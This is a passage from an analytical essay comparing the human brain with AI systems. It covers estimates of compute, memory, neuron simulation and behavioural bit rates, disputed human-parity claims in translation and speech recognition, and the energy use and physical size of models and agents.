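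He then suggests reducing the estimate by another large factor, perhaps 100, because software could run the brain's algorithms without simulating its neurons. He admits that he hasn't justified this number. One of his examples is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose processor ran at about 3 MHz. One programmer struggled to run a perfectly faithful imitation at full speed on a 3 GHz computer, yet less faithful imitations had played the same games on 25 MHz computers in the 1990s. The example supports a reduction of about 100 times compared with faithful simulation. But even the less faithful imitations needed a processor eight times faster than the original, so it doesn't show that software can do the brain's work with less computation than the brain uses.

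Byrnes considers 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound. The RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming, performs about 8 × 10¹³.

Critics object that a graphics card reaches this speed only when it multiplies large, dense tables of numbers. Most pairs of neurons have no connection, so a dense table of the brain's wiring would have at least ten times as many entries as there are synapses, nearly all of them zero. Processing 10¹⁵ entries 100 times a second would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The card would also have to fetch the weights from memory, which could slow it down even more than the arithmetic. These problems apply to software that copies the brain's wiring, but Byrnes argues that software doesn't need to copy it.

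Another objection is that one FLOP per spike ignores learning. Modeling about ten changing quantities around each synapse, updated 100 times a second, would take 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, or 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for the whole brain. Byrnes replies that the cortex probably learns only from unexpected events, and that fewer than 1% of spikes are involved in learning. Neither figure comes from a measurement, so this disagreement alone could move the estimate by a factor of a thousand.

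### How much a person stores

Byrnes also thinks that people store far less information than their synapses could hold. He guesses that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, would fit into 100 gigabytes with little loss. He also guesses that it contains 100 times more knowledge of subjects such as vocabulary, celebrity gossip and entomology than any one person has. One person's knowledge of this kind would then take about one gigabyte. If it fills a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex stores about 10 gigabytes, or less than a thousandth of a bit for each of 10¹⁴ synapses. As a check, a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second would need 25 years to accumulate 10 gigabytes. In a later correction, Byrnes considers 100 gigabytes instead, but thinks this makes little difference to his conclusion.

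The brain may have so many more synapses than artificial networks have parameters because synapses compute as well as store information. For example, each small patch of the visual cortex probably has to learn to detect edges for itself, while an artificial network can apply one set of parameters to every part of an image.

The main weakness is the comparison with GPT-3. It depends on GPT-3 already having everything a person needs to use language well, which is part of what the argument is supposed to establish. Spare capacity might also help people learn from few examples, by letting the brain keep track of many unlikely hypotheses until one turns out to be right. Byrnes accepts that this could take extra memory, but expects that a program could use a much smaller summary of its main beliefs most of the time.

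People with exceptional memories provide a test of Byrnes's 10-gigabyte figure. Kim Peek, an American savant, reportedly memorised about 9,000 books. At a megabyte each, they would take up about 9 gigabytes. But English is so predictable that the text would compress to roughly one gigabyte, leaving most of the 10 free.

### Imitating a single neuron

The most striking evidence for a higher figure comes from activity within individual neurons. Dendrites pass signals along and can also produce their own spikes. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as their cell bodies.

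David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London found that an artificial neural network needed five to eight layers to imitate a detailed computer simulation of one pyramidal cell. The network had to predict the simulated cell's voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond, from random spikes sent to the cell's synapses. The version that Carlsmith examined had seven layers of 128 channels, where a channel applies the same weights at successive moments. It explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, it gave a higher spike probability to the one with the spike 99.1% of the time.

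The second result is less impressive than it sounds because spikes are rare. A neuron that fires once a second is silent for 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, so a false alarm rate of 1% would produce about ten false spikes for every real one.

Carlsmith worked out the cost of running this network. Its first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps in each of 128 channels, and six more layers combine 128 channels in the same way:

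1,278 × 35 × 128 + 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 9 million multiplications and additions per millisecond.

Beniaguev and his colleagues' network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to imitate one neuron, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose response depends on the voltage around them. When the researchers removed these receptors' effects from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could imitate it.

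In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated cell, receptors included, with fewer than 10,000 parameters instead of the earlier network's millions. Their ELM neuron keeps a set of memory values that fade at different speeds, and a small network updates these values as spikes arrive. If each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, an ELM neuron needs at most 2 × 10⁷ FLOP/s, and 10¹¹ of them need at most 2 × 10¹⁸. The better design cut the estimate by a factor of about a thousand, but the result is still 20 times the top of Carlsmith's range. Human neurons may be harder to imitate, since Ido Aizenbud and colleagues reported in 2024 that simulated human pyramidal cells had more complex responses than those of rats.

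However, a network can perform a neuron's function without imitating the neuron. An imitation has to reproduce the cell's response to every pattern of input, including details that make no difference to the animal. As Carlsmith points out, it takes a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, even though a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work.

The difference between simulating a neural circuit and doing its job is clearest in the few circuits whose function researchers understand. One neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions seems to use complicated electrical processes to calculate logarithms, products and sums, which a computer can do directly in a handful of operations. In crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons produce the rhythms that move the stomach. Simulations of this circuit with very different synapse strengths produce nearly the same rhythm, so reproducing it doesn't require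 copying any particular set of strengths. But these circuits are simple and close to the senses or muscles, and neurons deep in the human cortex might make better use of their complexity.

Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a single living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that neurons do far more useful computation than simple models allow. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who advised Carlsmith, is very sceptical that it would work.

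Some estimates are higher still because they include chemistry inside the cell. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) gave figures ranging from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a simple model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for the random behaviour of single molecules. At a workshop on simulating whole brains, most participants seemed to think the necessary level of detail would require between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. However, the poll was informal and the participants were hardly a representative sample.

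### Ten bits per second

Measurements of behaviour give a strikingly small number. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people perceive, think and act at only about 10 bits per second. They calculate the information in behaviour as

I = H(A) − H(A|C).

H(A) measures the uncertainty about a person's next action. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains once you know the task and everything the person has done so far, so it covers variation irrelevant to doing the task correctly. For a typist, this includes whether they hold a key for 91 or 92 milliseconds, but not which key they press.

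A good typist produces two words a second, or about ten characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives a rate of about 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters, so they clearly rely on this predictability. Memory contests avoid the limits of finger speed. A shuffled deck of cards has 52! ≈ 2²²⁶ possible orders, and a champion memorised one in 12.74 seconds, a rate of about 18 bits per second. The rates that Zheng and Meister list range from about 5 bits per second, for pressing a key when a lamp lights up, to 30–50, for recognising objects, so 10 bits per second is only a rough figure.

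The senses take in far more information than behaviour reflects. The six million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can each transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 billion. Behaviour reflects about one in every hundred million of the bits these cells can transmit.

Zheng and Meister add that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as a whole person does. This assumes that the neuron fires a few spikes per second and that each spike carries two bits. At Lennie's average of 0.16 spikes per second, it would transmit only about 0.3 bits per second.

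Zheng and Meister's result supports Byrnes's low estimate of memory. A person who absorbed 10 bits per second for 100 years without sleeping would take in less than four gigabytes, and the genome could contribute at most another 0.8 gigabytes. They put the capacity of the synapses at about 50 terabytes, ten thousand times that total.

But the estimate holds only if people don't unconsciously absorb information much faster. Zheng and Meister argue that they don't, citing experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. If the kittens saw lines only within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, their brains could learn the change by storing log₂(180/40) ≈ 2 bits. This argument seems hasty, because those 2 bits cover only how often lines of each orientation appear. Learning what faces, fabrics and moving water look like could take far more information.

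Even if 10 bits per second is right, the brain may still do a great deal of computation, because the rate measures the information in a person's choices, not the computation behind them. A chess player who chooses among 30 legal moves conveys about five bits, whether the choice took a second or half an hour. In an extreme case, a person could take in the 240 digits of the number RSA-240 in about 80 seconds at 10 bits per second, but finding its two prime factors took computers the equivalent of 900 years on a single processor core. Even on an ordinary task like writing, two language models can produce text at the same speed when one has 100 times as many parameters and uses about 100 times as much computation per token.

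Zheng and Meister find it puzzling that the brain needs so many neurons to produce behaviour that carries so few bits per second, but they don't claim that it computes little. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can make simple decisions much as monkeys do, and the human prefrontal cortex, which helps to plan and control behaviour, has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit fly brains. One possibility they raise is that the extra neurons route information between thousands of small tasks, such as checking a mirror and then reading a road sign. This routing would add almost nothing to the bits per second in a driver's behaviour, but a machine that replaced the driver would still have to do it in some form.

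## Comparing networks and brain regions task by task

Estimates built up from neurons and synapses vary so much mainly because nobody knows how much of a neuron's activity matters. Drexler's report for the Future of Humanity Institute avoids that problem by treating the brain as a black box. Suppose a network performs a task as well and as fast as a person, using a fraction *a* of a machine's capacity, and the same task uses a fraction *b* of the brain. The machine then has the capacity of *b/a* brains.

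For example, suppose a machine performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and a network needs 10¹² FLOP/s to match a person at a task that occupies a hundredth of the brain. The machine could do a thousand such tasks at once and the brain only a hundred, so the machine is equivalent to ten brains, and one brain to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

Drexler applies this to three tasks, using a machine of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and rounding heavily:

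| Task at human speed | Network's cost (FLOP/s) | Share of machine, a | Share of brain, b | Brains per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting 10 images a second into 1,000 categories | 10¹⁰ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 100 |
| Transcribing one speaker | 10⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 1,000 |
| Translating one sentence a second | 10¹¹ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 100 |

The values of b are his own judgements. He takes the visual cortex to be at least a tenth of the brain and guesses that sorting images would need 1% of it. For speech, he assumes a tenth of a region that makes up 1% of the brain. For translation, he assumes 1% of the brain's activity, to cover vocabulary, syntax and idiom but not any broader understanding. As a check, he converts Moravec's retina comparison into the same terms and gets about 10 brains per machine, or more than 100 if an active retina does more work than average brain tissue.

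Drexler concludes that a machine of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which cost $150,000 in 2017, probably equals or exceeds the brain in raw capacity. His estimate of the machine's capacity relative to the brain's is proportional to b, the fraction of the brain a task needs, so a tenfold error in b changes the estimate tenfold. For the early stages of vision, he thinks a value above 0.1 or below 0.001 would be hard to defend, which still leaves a hundredfold range. But on his figures, the machine falls short of one brain only if b is smaller than a, the fraction of the machine the network needs. For images, the task would have to need less than a hundred-thousandth of the brain, or about a million neurons.

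### The same calculation with newer networks

Drexler's figure for the computation needed to classify images is uncertain. It comes from Inception, a network design that Google published in 2014. In a single pass, the original network left the correct category out of its top five guesses for about 10% of images. Google cut this to 6.7% by running seven networks on 144 crops of each image, a total of 1,008 passes. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, who practised on the categories beforehand, had an error rate of about 5%. A 2015 version of Inception reached 5.6% in one pass, but it needed five billion multiplications and as many additions per image. At ten images a second, that is 10¹¹ FLOP/s, ten times Drexler's figure, so the machine is equivalent to 10 brains instead of 100.

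A much larger image model gives a very different answer. Meta released DINOv3 in August 2025, and its biggest version has 6.7 billion parameters. It cuts a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into 256 patches and passes every patch through all of its layers, which takes about

2 × 6.7 × 10⁹ × 256 ≈ 3.4 × 10¹² FLOP per picture,

or 3.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. With a simple classifier on top, it picks the right one of the 1,000 categories on its first guess about 88% of the time. Networks with that score usually have the right answer among their top five guesses for about 98% of pictures, which is better than Karpathy managed.

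Nvidia's speech recognition model Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2, released in May 2025, has 600 million parameters and compresses sound into 12.5 steps a second, so it needs about 2 × 6 × 10⁸ × 12.5 = 1.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second of speech. On audiobook recordings, it gets 1.7% of words wrong when the recording is clear and 3.2% when it is harder. In 2015, Baidu's researchers measured error rates of 5.8% and 12.7% for crowd workers on the same recordings, though professional transcribers would presumably do better.

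The table shows how many brains a machine of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is worth for three values of b:

| Network | Cost at human speed (FLOP/s) | b = 10⁻⁴ | b = 10⁻³ | b = 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (2015 version) | 10¹¹ | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| DINOv3, largest version (2025) | 3.4 × 10¹³ | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Deep Speech 2 (2015) | 10⁹ | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Parakeet (2025) | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 7 | 70 | 700 |

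Drexler's conclusion holds for speech but not for the largest image model. However, the running claim depends on the network that performs well enough with the least compute. A model like DINOv3 is also a poor match for a b of 10⁻³, because Meta built it to support many visual tasks besides classifying images.

### Model size and cortex size

Another comparison sets a network's parameters against the synapses in the part of the cortex that does similar work. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons. If each has 1,000 synapses, rough estimates of each region's share give the following numbers:

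| Function | Share of cortex | Synapses | Network | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 30% | 5 × 10¹² | DINOv3, largest version | 7 × 10⁹ |
| Hearing | 7% | 10¹² | Parakeet | 6 × 10⁸ |
| Language | 6% | 10¹² | PaLM (Google, 2022) | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| Language | 6% | 10¹² | Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, 2025) | 10¹² |

Language models are about as large as the language areas, while the vision and speech models are hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the regions they correspond to. This comparison can't show whether the smaller models use their parameters much more efficiently than the cortex uses its synapses, or whether the cortex does a great deal that they don't.

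Comparing parameters with synapses also doesn't measure how much computation a network uses. DINOv3 uses each parameter 256 times per picture, once for every patch. If each use counted as a separate connection, the model would have 1.7 × 10¹² connections, about a third of the synapse count for the visual cortex. Kimi K2, by contrast, uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for any one token. The synapse counts are uncertain too, since many neurons in the cortex may have closer to 10,000 synapses than 1,000.

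Matching parameters to synapses has also led to a poor forecast. Extrapolations from GPT-3 suggested that language models would need more than 10¹⁴ parameters, about as many as the brain has synapses, to score roughly as well as humans on language tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored 44%, and experts in each subject would score an estimated 90%. Kimi K2 scores about 89% with a hundredth of the predicted number of parameters. Exam questions that leaked into its training data may explain some of the gain, but probably not most of it.

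### A claim of human parity, and what happened to it

All of Drexler's ratios assume that the networks match human performance. The best-documented dispute over such a claim concerns the translation of Chinese news into English. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) claimed in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that a Microsoft system had reached the quality of professional translators. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between human judges' scores for the machine and human translations.

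Bilingual crowd workers saw one sentence and one translation at a time and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The machine averaged 69.0 and the professional translations 68.5. Microsoft's and Google's public services scored 56.0 and 54.1. Hassan and colleagues didn't claim that the system was free of errors or that the result would hold for other languages and subjects. Their definition of parity has a weakness, because careless or insensitive judging makes a real difference harder to detect and so makes parity easier to reach.

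The system also took a lot of computation to run, because it used nine separate networks that each proposed eight translations, and then ranked them all. Drexler's compute figure is for an earlier Google system, which Google had claimed only approached human accuracy on some tests.

Later that year, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested the same translations differently. They hired professional translators to judge which of two versions was better, with ties allowed. Some compared the translations with the Chinese originals for accuracy, while others saw only the English and judged how well it read. All of them judged both single sentences in random order and whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences.

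| Judgement | Preferred the human version (ties excluded) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 86 of 189 | No |
| Meaning, whole articles | 104 of 178 | Yes |
| Quality of English, single sentences | 106 of 172 | Yes |
| Quality of English, whole articles | 99 of 143 | Yes |

In one six-sentence article, the human translator consistently called an app "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A judge who sees only one of these sentences can't notice the inconsistency. The machine couldn't detect it either, because it translated every sentence separately. The test was small, with eight judges who often disagreed with one another, and Läubli and colleagues say it wasn't a direct replication.

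A second re-test supports them on different grounds. The original test set included articles first written in English, so the machine was partly translating translations. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) reports that on text originally written in Chinese, the human translations were significantly better, even according to Microsoft's own judgements. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and saw a wider gap between the human and machine translations. *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020) points out that the original test followed the usual practice for machines, in which unqualified raters give many sentences an overall score, whereas a human translator's work is normally checked by a qualified colleague who marks specific errors. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language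 Translation* (2020) concludes that tests of parity should use professional judges and whole documents.

The 2018 claim was therefore premature, but machines have since caught up on similar text. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, looked at the annual competition that had supplied the 2018 articles, where annotators mark each error and its severity. The human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year it came second in translations from Japanese to Chinese and eighth from English to Spanish, while two human translations from English to German came sixth and ninth.

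These rankings somewhat overstate how well machines translate compared with people. The winner is the best of more than a dozen systems, chosen after scoring, while there are only one or two human translations, which aren't necessarily good. In 2023, the human translation from Chinese to English ranked twelfth of 16, and annotators found errors in 87% of its segments. A careful translator would surely have done better.

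Harder texts also remain a problem. WMT (2025), the conference that runs the competition, describes general translation between widely used languages as nearly human in quality, but considers translation in science, finance and law, where terms must be correct and consistent, far from solved. It also warns that good average scores can hide fluent but seriously misleading mistakes. According to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi et al., 2025), the 2025 competition used professional annotators, whole documents and more complex source texts.

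Better machine translation has required more computation. Today's strongest translators are large language models, and one with 100 billion parameters would need about 6 × 10¹² FLOP for a 30-token sentence, 60 times Drexler's figure. At his b of 10⁻², his machine would then be equivalent to 1.7 brains instead of 100. But one sentence a second is closer to the speed at which people read than translate. A professional translates perhaps 2,500 words in a working day, or a 20-word sentence every four minutes. Even if only 1% of the brain were at work during that time, it would perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per sentence by Carlsmith's best guess, hundreds of times as much as the model.

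### Speech and unusual images

Claims that systems transcribe speech as well as people have also depended on which people took the test. In 2016, Microsoft announced that its system had matched a professional transcription service on recorded telephone conversations, where each got 5.9% of words wrong. IBM then hired transcribers who checked their work more carefully, and the best of them got only 5.1% wrong, compared with 5.5% for IBM's system. On calls between friends and relatives, which are harder to follow, the transcriber got 6.8% wrong and the system 10.3%. Systems have improved since then, but their accuracy still depends on who is speaking. Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems in 2020 and found average error rates of 35% for Black American speakers and 19% for white ones. Since the same kind of network did far better with one group than the other, the most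 likely cause is a shortage of suitable training data, which is a problem for the training claim more than the running claim.

In vision, networks fail most clearly on pictures unlike their training data. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People identified the object by its shape about 96% of the time, while a standard network did so 22% of the time. By 2023, a Google model with 22 billion parameters had reached 87%.

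Geirhos and his colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2021, collecting 85,000 judgements from 90 people on pictures that had been turned into sketches, blurred, stripped of colour or covered in noise. The best networks, most of them trained on far more pictures than earlier ones, were more accurate than people on most of these tests, but they still made mistakes on different pictures than people did. The people saw each picture only briefly, so the result applies to quick glances.

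In 2024, Netta Ollikka and colleagues tested people and networks on pictures of objects in unusual poses, such as a vehicle on its back. With unlimited viewing time, people recognised the objects very well, while most networks did badly, including several leading models that handle both text and images. When the researchers shortened the viewing time, people's performance fell to the level of the networks. This suggests that a single pass through a network corresponds to a glance, and that people use additional steps to recognise the harder pictures. A fair comparison would therefore count the extra brain time and also allow the network extra passes. Google's Gemini 1.5 did well on the unusual poses, so at least one network can do the task, but its running cost is unknown because Google hasn't published the model's size.

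Tiny changes made to a picture to fool a network are a harder problem to solve. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained networks to resist them, using small pictures of ten kinds of thing. Their best network classified 74% of the altered pictures correctly, compared with nearly 100% for ordinary networks on unaltered pictures. They estimated that people would get about 90%, because some of the changes make a picture look like something else even to a person. They projected that larger networks and training sets would slowly raise accuracy towards 90%, but would require an impractical amount of computation.

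The vulnerability of networks to these attacks is probably the best candidate for a counterexample in vision. But a program tailors the attacks to a particular network using access to every parameter, and nobody has that kind of access to a person's brain. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found in 2018 that changes designed to fool a group of networks also made people err more often when they saw the pictures for less than a tenth of a second. People might look less robust if attackers could optimise pictures against them directly.

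### What else the brain region does

The main objection to Drexler's method is that a brain region does much more than the test covers. Even while a person is identifying a dog breed, the visual cortex also judges distance, follows movement and helps guide the hands. Drexler accepts that no part of the brain performs exactly the same task as a network. He says that the early stages of an image network resemble those of human vision, but that the resemblance fades at later stages, and that even early human vision depends on attention and on feedback from other areas.

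Drexler replies that b stands for only the part of the brain's activity that would be enough for the network's task alone, not the whole region, so he counts just 1% of the visual cortex for image recognition. If 1% is about right, he has already allowed for the region's other work. But nobody has measured this figure. Brain scans can show that an area becomes more active during a task, but not how little of it could do that task by itself. Drexler also argues that his results agree across several tasks, so b would have to be implausibly small in every case to reverse his conclusion. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose all the values of b himself and could have erred in the same direction each time.

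One way around this problem is to compare a whole region with a network that does more of its work. DINOv3 can also help to estimate depth, outline objects and follow them through a video. Suppose its largest version did everything the visual cortex does, and the visual cortex is 20% of the brain. The whole brain would then be equivalent to 3.4 × 10¹³ / 0.2 = 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Using sharper pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which contain 16 times as many patches, raises the estimate to about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. These estimates fall on either side of Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but both would be higher if human vision needs abilities that DINOv3 lacks.

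Total compute gives another way to assess the objection. Based on Carlsmith's guess, the visual cortex's share of the brain's computation is 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That is enough to run 2,000 networks simultaneously if each uses as much compute as the 2015 version of Inception, or about six copies of the largest DINOv3. If separate small networks could handle the other visual tasks with as little compute as Inception uses to classify images, the visual cortex would have to perform about 2,000 such tasks at once before the networks needed more compute than it does.

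## Energy use and physical size

The brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to run language models, can draw 700, or 35 times as much. Their relative efficiency also depends on how much work each does. A data-centre chip serves many users at once and can generate text for each of them faster than a person talks. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu et al., 2026) measured the energy use of 46 models on Nvidia chips. One of them, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 32B, could hold 512 conversations at once on a B200, a newer chip that draws up to 1,000 watts, so each conversation took at most 2 watts.

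A fairer measure is energy per task:

energy per task = power × time / tasks completed.

Failed attempts add to the time but not to the number of tasks completed. If someone writes four articles in an eight-hour day, their 20-watt brain uses 20 × 8 / 4 = 40 watt-hours (Wh) per article, where 1 Wh is 3,600 joules. The B200 used 0.151 joules per token in these conversations, or 95 joules for an average answer of 627 tokens, which is what a brain uses in about five seconds.

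### Energy per token

*Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) compares the energy that people and language models use per token. People converse at 100 to 300 words per minute. At two tokens per word, this is 3.3 to 10 tokens per second, so a 20-watt brain uses 2 to 6 joules per token. Language models running on the Nvidia A10, an older chip, used a similar amount or less per token.

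The comparison set a low bar for the models by including any that scored at least as well as GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely hold a conversation. Newer measurements cover more capable models. Chung and colleagues found that a Qwen 3 model with 235 billion parameters needed about 0.4 joules per token at its most efficient setting, still a fifth of the lowest human figure. They counted only the energy used by the chips, not by the rest of the data centre.

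A bigger weakness is that a token can represent very different amounts of work. People talk much faster than they write anything difficult. Someone who spends eight hours on a 3,000-word report produces about 4,000 tokens, at 144 joules of brain energy each. Models also write many tokens that nobody reads. In Chung and colleagues' tests, answers to hard science questions averaged 6,988 tokens, most of them reasoning, and took 25 times as much energy as answers in ordinary conversation, which averaged 717 tokens. Energy per token is therefore useful only together with the number of tokens a task requires.

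Olin-Ammentorp also compares energy per operation, and estimates that the brain performs about 20 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt. The paper puts the number of synapses at 500 billion, but its estimate requires 500 trillion. The earlier range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second gives between 0.5 and 50 trillion per second per watt. An H100 peaks at about 3 trillion eight-bit operations per second per watt, which is within that range if one operation is equivalent to one spike at a synapse.

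### Energy for a day's work

Suppose a person takes eight hours to write a report. In that time their brain uses 160 Wh, and their whole body, at about 100 watts, uses 800 Wh.

Suppose an agent produces an equally good report by writing 100,000 tokens, including reasoning and drafts, and reading 200,000 tokens of new material. It also rereads earlier text each time it calls the model, which we can assume adds two million tokens. Providers store the results of processing this text, so rereading it takes much less computation than reading it for the first time.

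*Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) estimates the energy per token for each of these activities from published figures for chatbot queries. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of energy estimates, lists the results as 1,950 Wh per million tokens written, 390 Wh per million new tokens read and 39 Wh per million tokens reread. At these rates, the report would take 195 + 78 + 78 = 351 Wh.

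The measured 0.4 joules per token gives a much lower figure. Writing 100,000 tokens takes 40,000 joules. If reading and rereading use energy in the same proportion to writing as in Couch's estimates, each adds 16,000 joules, for a total of 72,000 joules, or 20 Wh. Google found that its active AI chips account for only 58% of the energy behind a typical answer, so including the rest of the server, idle machines and cooling multiplies the total by about 1.7.

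| Estimate for the agent | Normal run (Wh) | Run with 20 times as many tokens (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate, chips only | 20 | 400 |
| Measured rate, with overhead | 34 | 690 |
| Couch's rates | 350 | 7,000 |

The normal run passes the factor-of-ten test on every estimate. The long run passes at the measured rate, but at Couch's rates it uses 44 times as much energy as the brain and nine times as much as the body. The rates differ so much partly because Chung and colleagues measured an open model under efficient conditions, while Couch had to infer rates from estimates for commercial models whose sizes are secret.

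Longer reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy enough to justify the extra energy. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) describes tests in which three models could use up to 64, 256 or 1,024 reasoning tokens. In one case, correct answers per joule fell by a factor of about four as the limit rose.

### Estimates for chatbots and agents

A short chatbot answer uses about as much energy as a brain does in a minute, and a person would usually need several minutes to write one. OpenAI's chief executive gave an average of 0.34 Wh for ChatGPT in 2025, without explaining the calculation, and Google measured a median of 0.24 Wh for its Gemini app. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, estimated a median of 0.31 Wh for very large models, rising to 3.91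 Wh for answers 15 times longer.

Agents use far more. Bahi's reference figures, with the equivalent running time of a brain, are:

| Task | Energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Time for a 20-watt brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 1 minute |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 14 minutes |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 7.5 hours |
| One developer's daily use of coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | 4.5 days |

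At 150 Wh, a coding agent passes the factor-of-ten test only if its task would take a person at least 45 minutes. The energy use in the last row is about 13 times what a brain uses in an eight-hour working day, so the agents would narrowly fail the test if they did only one person's work. However, a developer who runs agents all day may get much more done than one person could without them, and nobody has measured how much more.

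The agent figures are also the least reliable in the database. They come from the usage logs of two people, and no provider publishes the energy needed to reread stored text. One of the two, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, assumed it could be anywhere from 1% to 25% of the energy needed for new text.

Measurements on small computers avoid this problem because researchers can record the power drawn by the whole device. They also answer the objection that networks are efficient only when hundreds of users share a chip. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent made 12 attempts at engineering tasks on a local machine that drew an average of 25 to 34 watts, slightly more than a brain. Each attempt used 42 to 102 Wh, with a median of 79 Wh, about what a brain uses in four hours. One successful attempt to locate a fault in a power system took nearly three hours.

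Smaller tasks need much less energy. *AgentStop* (2026) covers agents that tried to fix real software bugs on consumer devices, using a model with 30 billion parameters. A failed attempt used about 3 Wh, which is roughly what a human brain uses in nine minutes. If successful attempts used the same amount and one in three attempts succeeded, each fix would take 9 Wh, which a brain uses in less than half an hour.

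### Fitting a model into a skull

Companies rarely publish the sizes of their best models, so large open models are the best guide to the hardware such models need. Kimi K2's trillion parameters fill about 1,000 gigabytes at eight bits each. A B200 has 180 gigabytes of memory, so holding the parameters takes six B200s, and Nvidia's standard server has eight. The server takes up about 190 litres, compared with about 1.4 for a brain. If one server replaced one person, it would fail the test on size by a wide margin. If the server did the work of 100 people, each person's share would be only about two litres, but sharing would not help a machine that has to carry its own computer.

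Storage takes up very little space. A memory card smaller than a fingernail can hold all of Kimi K2's parameters. But at 200 megabytes per second, the card would take 160 seconds to supply the 32 billion parameters used for each token, so the model would write about one word every three and a half minutes. Most of a server's bulk is equipment for moving data quickly, supplying power and removing heat. By one estimate, a graphics chip gives off almost 1,000 times as much heat per unit of surface area as a brain.

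Smaller models already fit in a compact desktop computer. Nvidia's DGX Spark, released in 2025, has 128 gigabytes of memory in a 1.1-litre case. It can run OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scores about 90% on MMLU, roughly the same as Kimi K2. However, OpenAI reported that the model correctly answered only 17% of questions in a test of obscure facts. Most people would also do badly on that test, so the score doesn't necessarily mean the model fails to match human performance.

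The 30-billion-parameter model in *AgentStop* needs about 15 gigabytes of memory at four bits per parameter, so it fits on a good laptop. Phones can hold models with a few billion parameters. Apple's on-device model has about three billion and can summarise messages and rewrite text, but Apple says it isn't meant to be a chatbot for general knowledge.

### Where the energy goes

Chips use much of their energy to move data. At 16 bits per parameter, Qwen 3 32B occupies 5 × 10¹¹ bits. Moving one bit about three centimetres from memory to processor takes roughly 3 × 10⁻¹² joules, so fetching every parameter once takes 1.5 joules, ten times the total energy per token that Chung and colleagues measured. The chip saves most of this energy by fetching each parameter once for a whole batch of conversations. In a batch of 512, fetching the parameters takes 0.003 joules per token. Chung and colleagues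 found that larger batches can cut the total energy per token by a factor of three to five.

Idle parts of a chip also waste power while waiting for data. Using only some of a model's parameters for each token can reduce energy use. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model that uses all its parameters needed 3.56 times as much energy per token as one that uses three billion of its 30 billion. Even when models use every parameter, energy rises more slowly than size. According to *TokenPowerBench* (2025), going from one billion to 70 billion parameters in Meta's Llama 3 family raised the energy per token 7.3 times.

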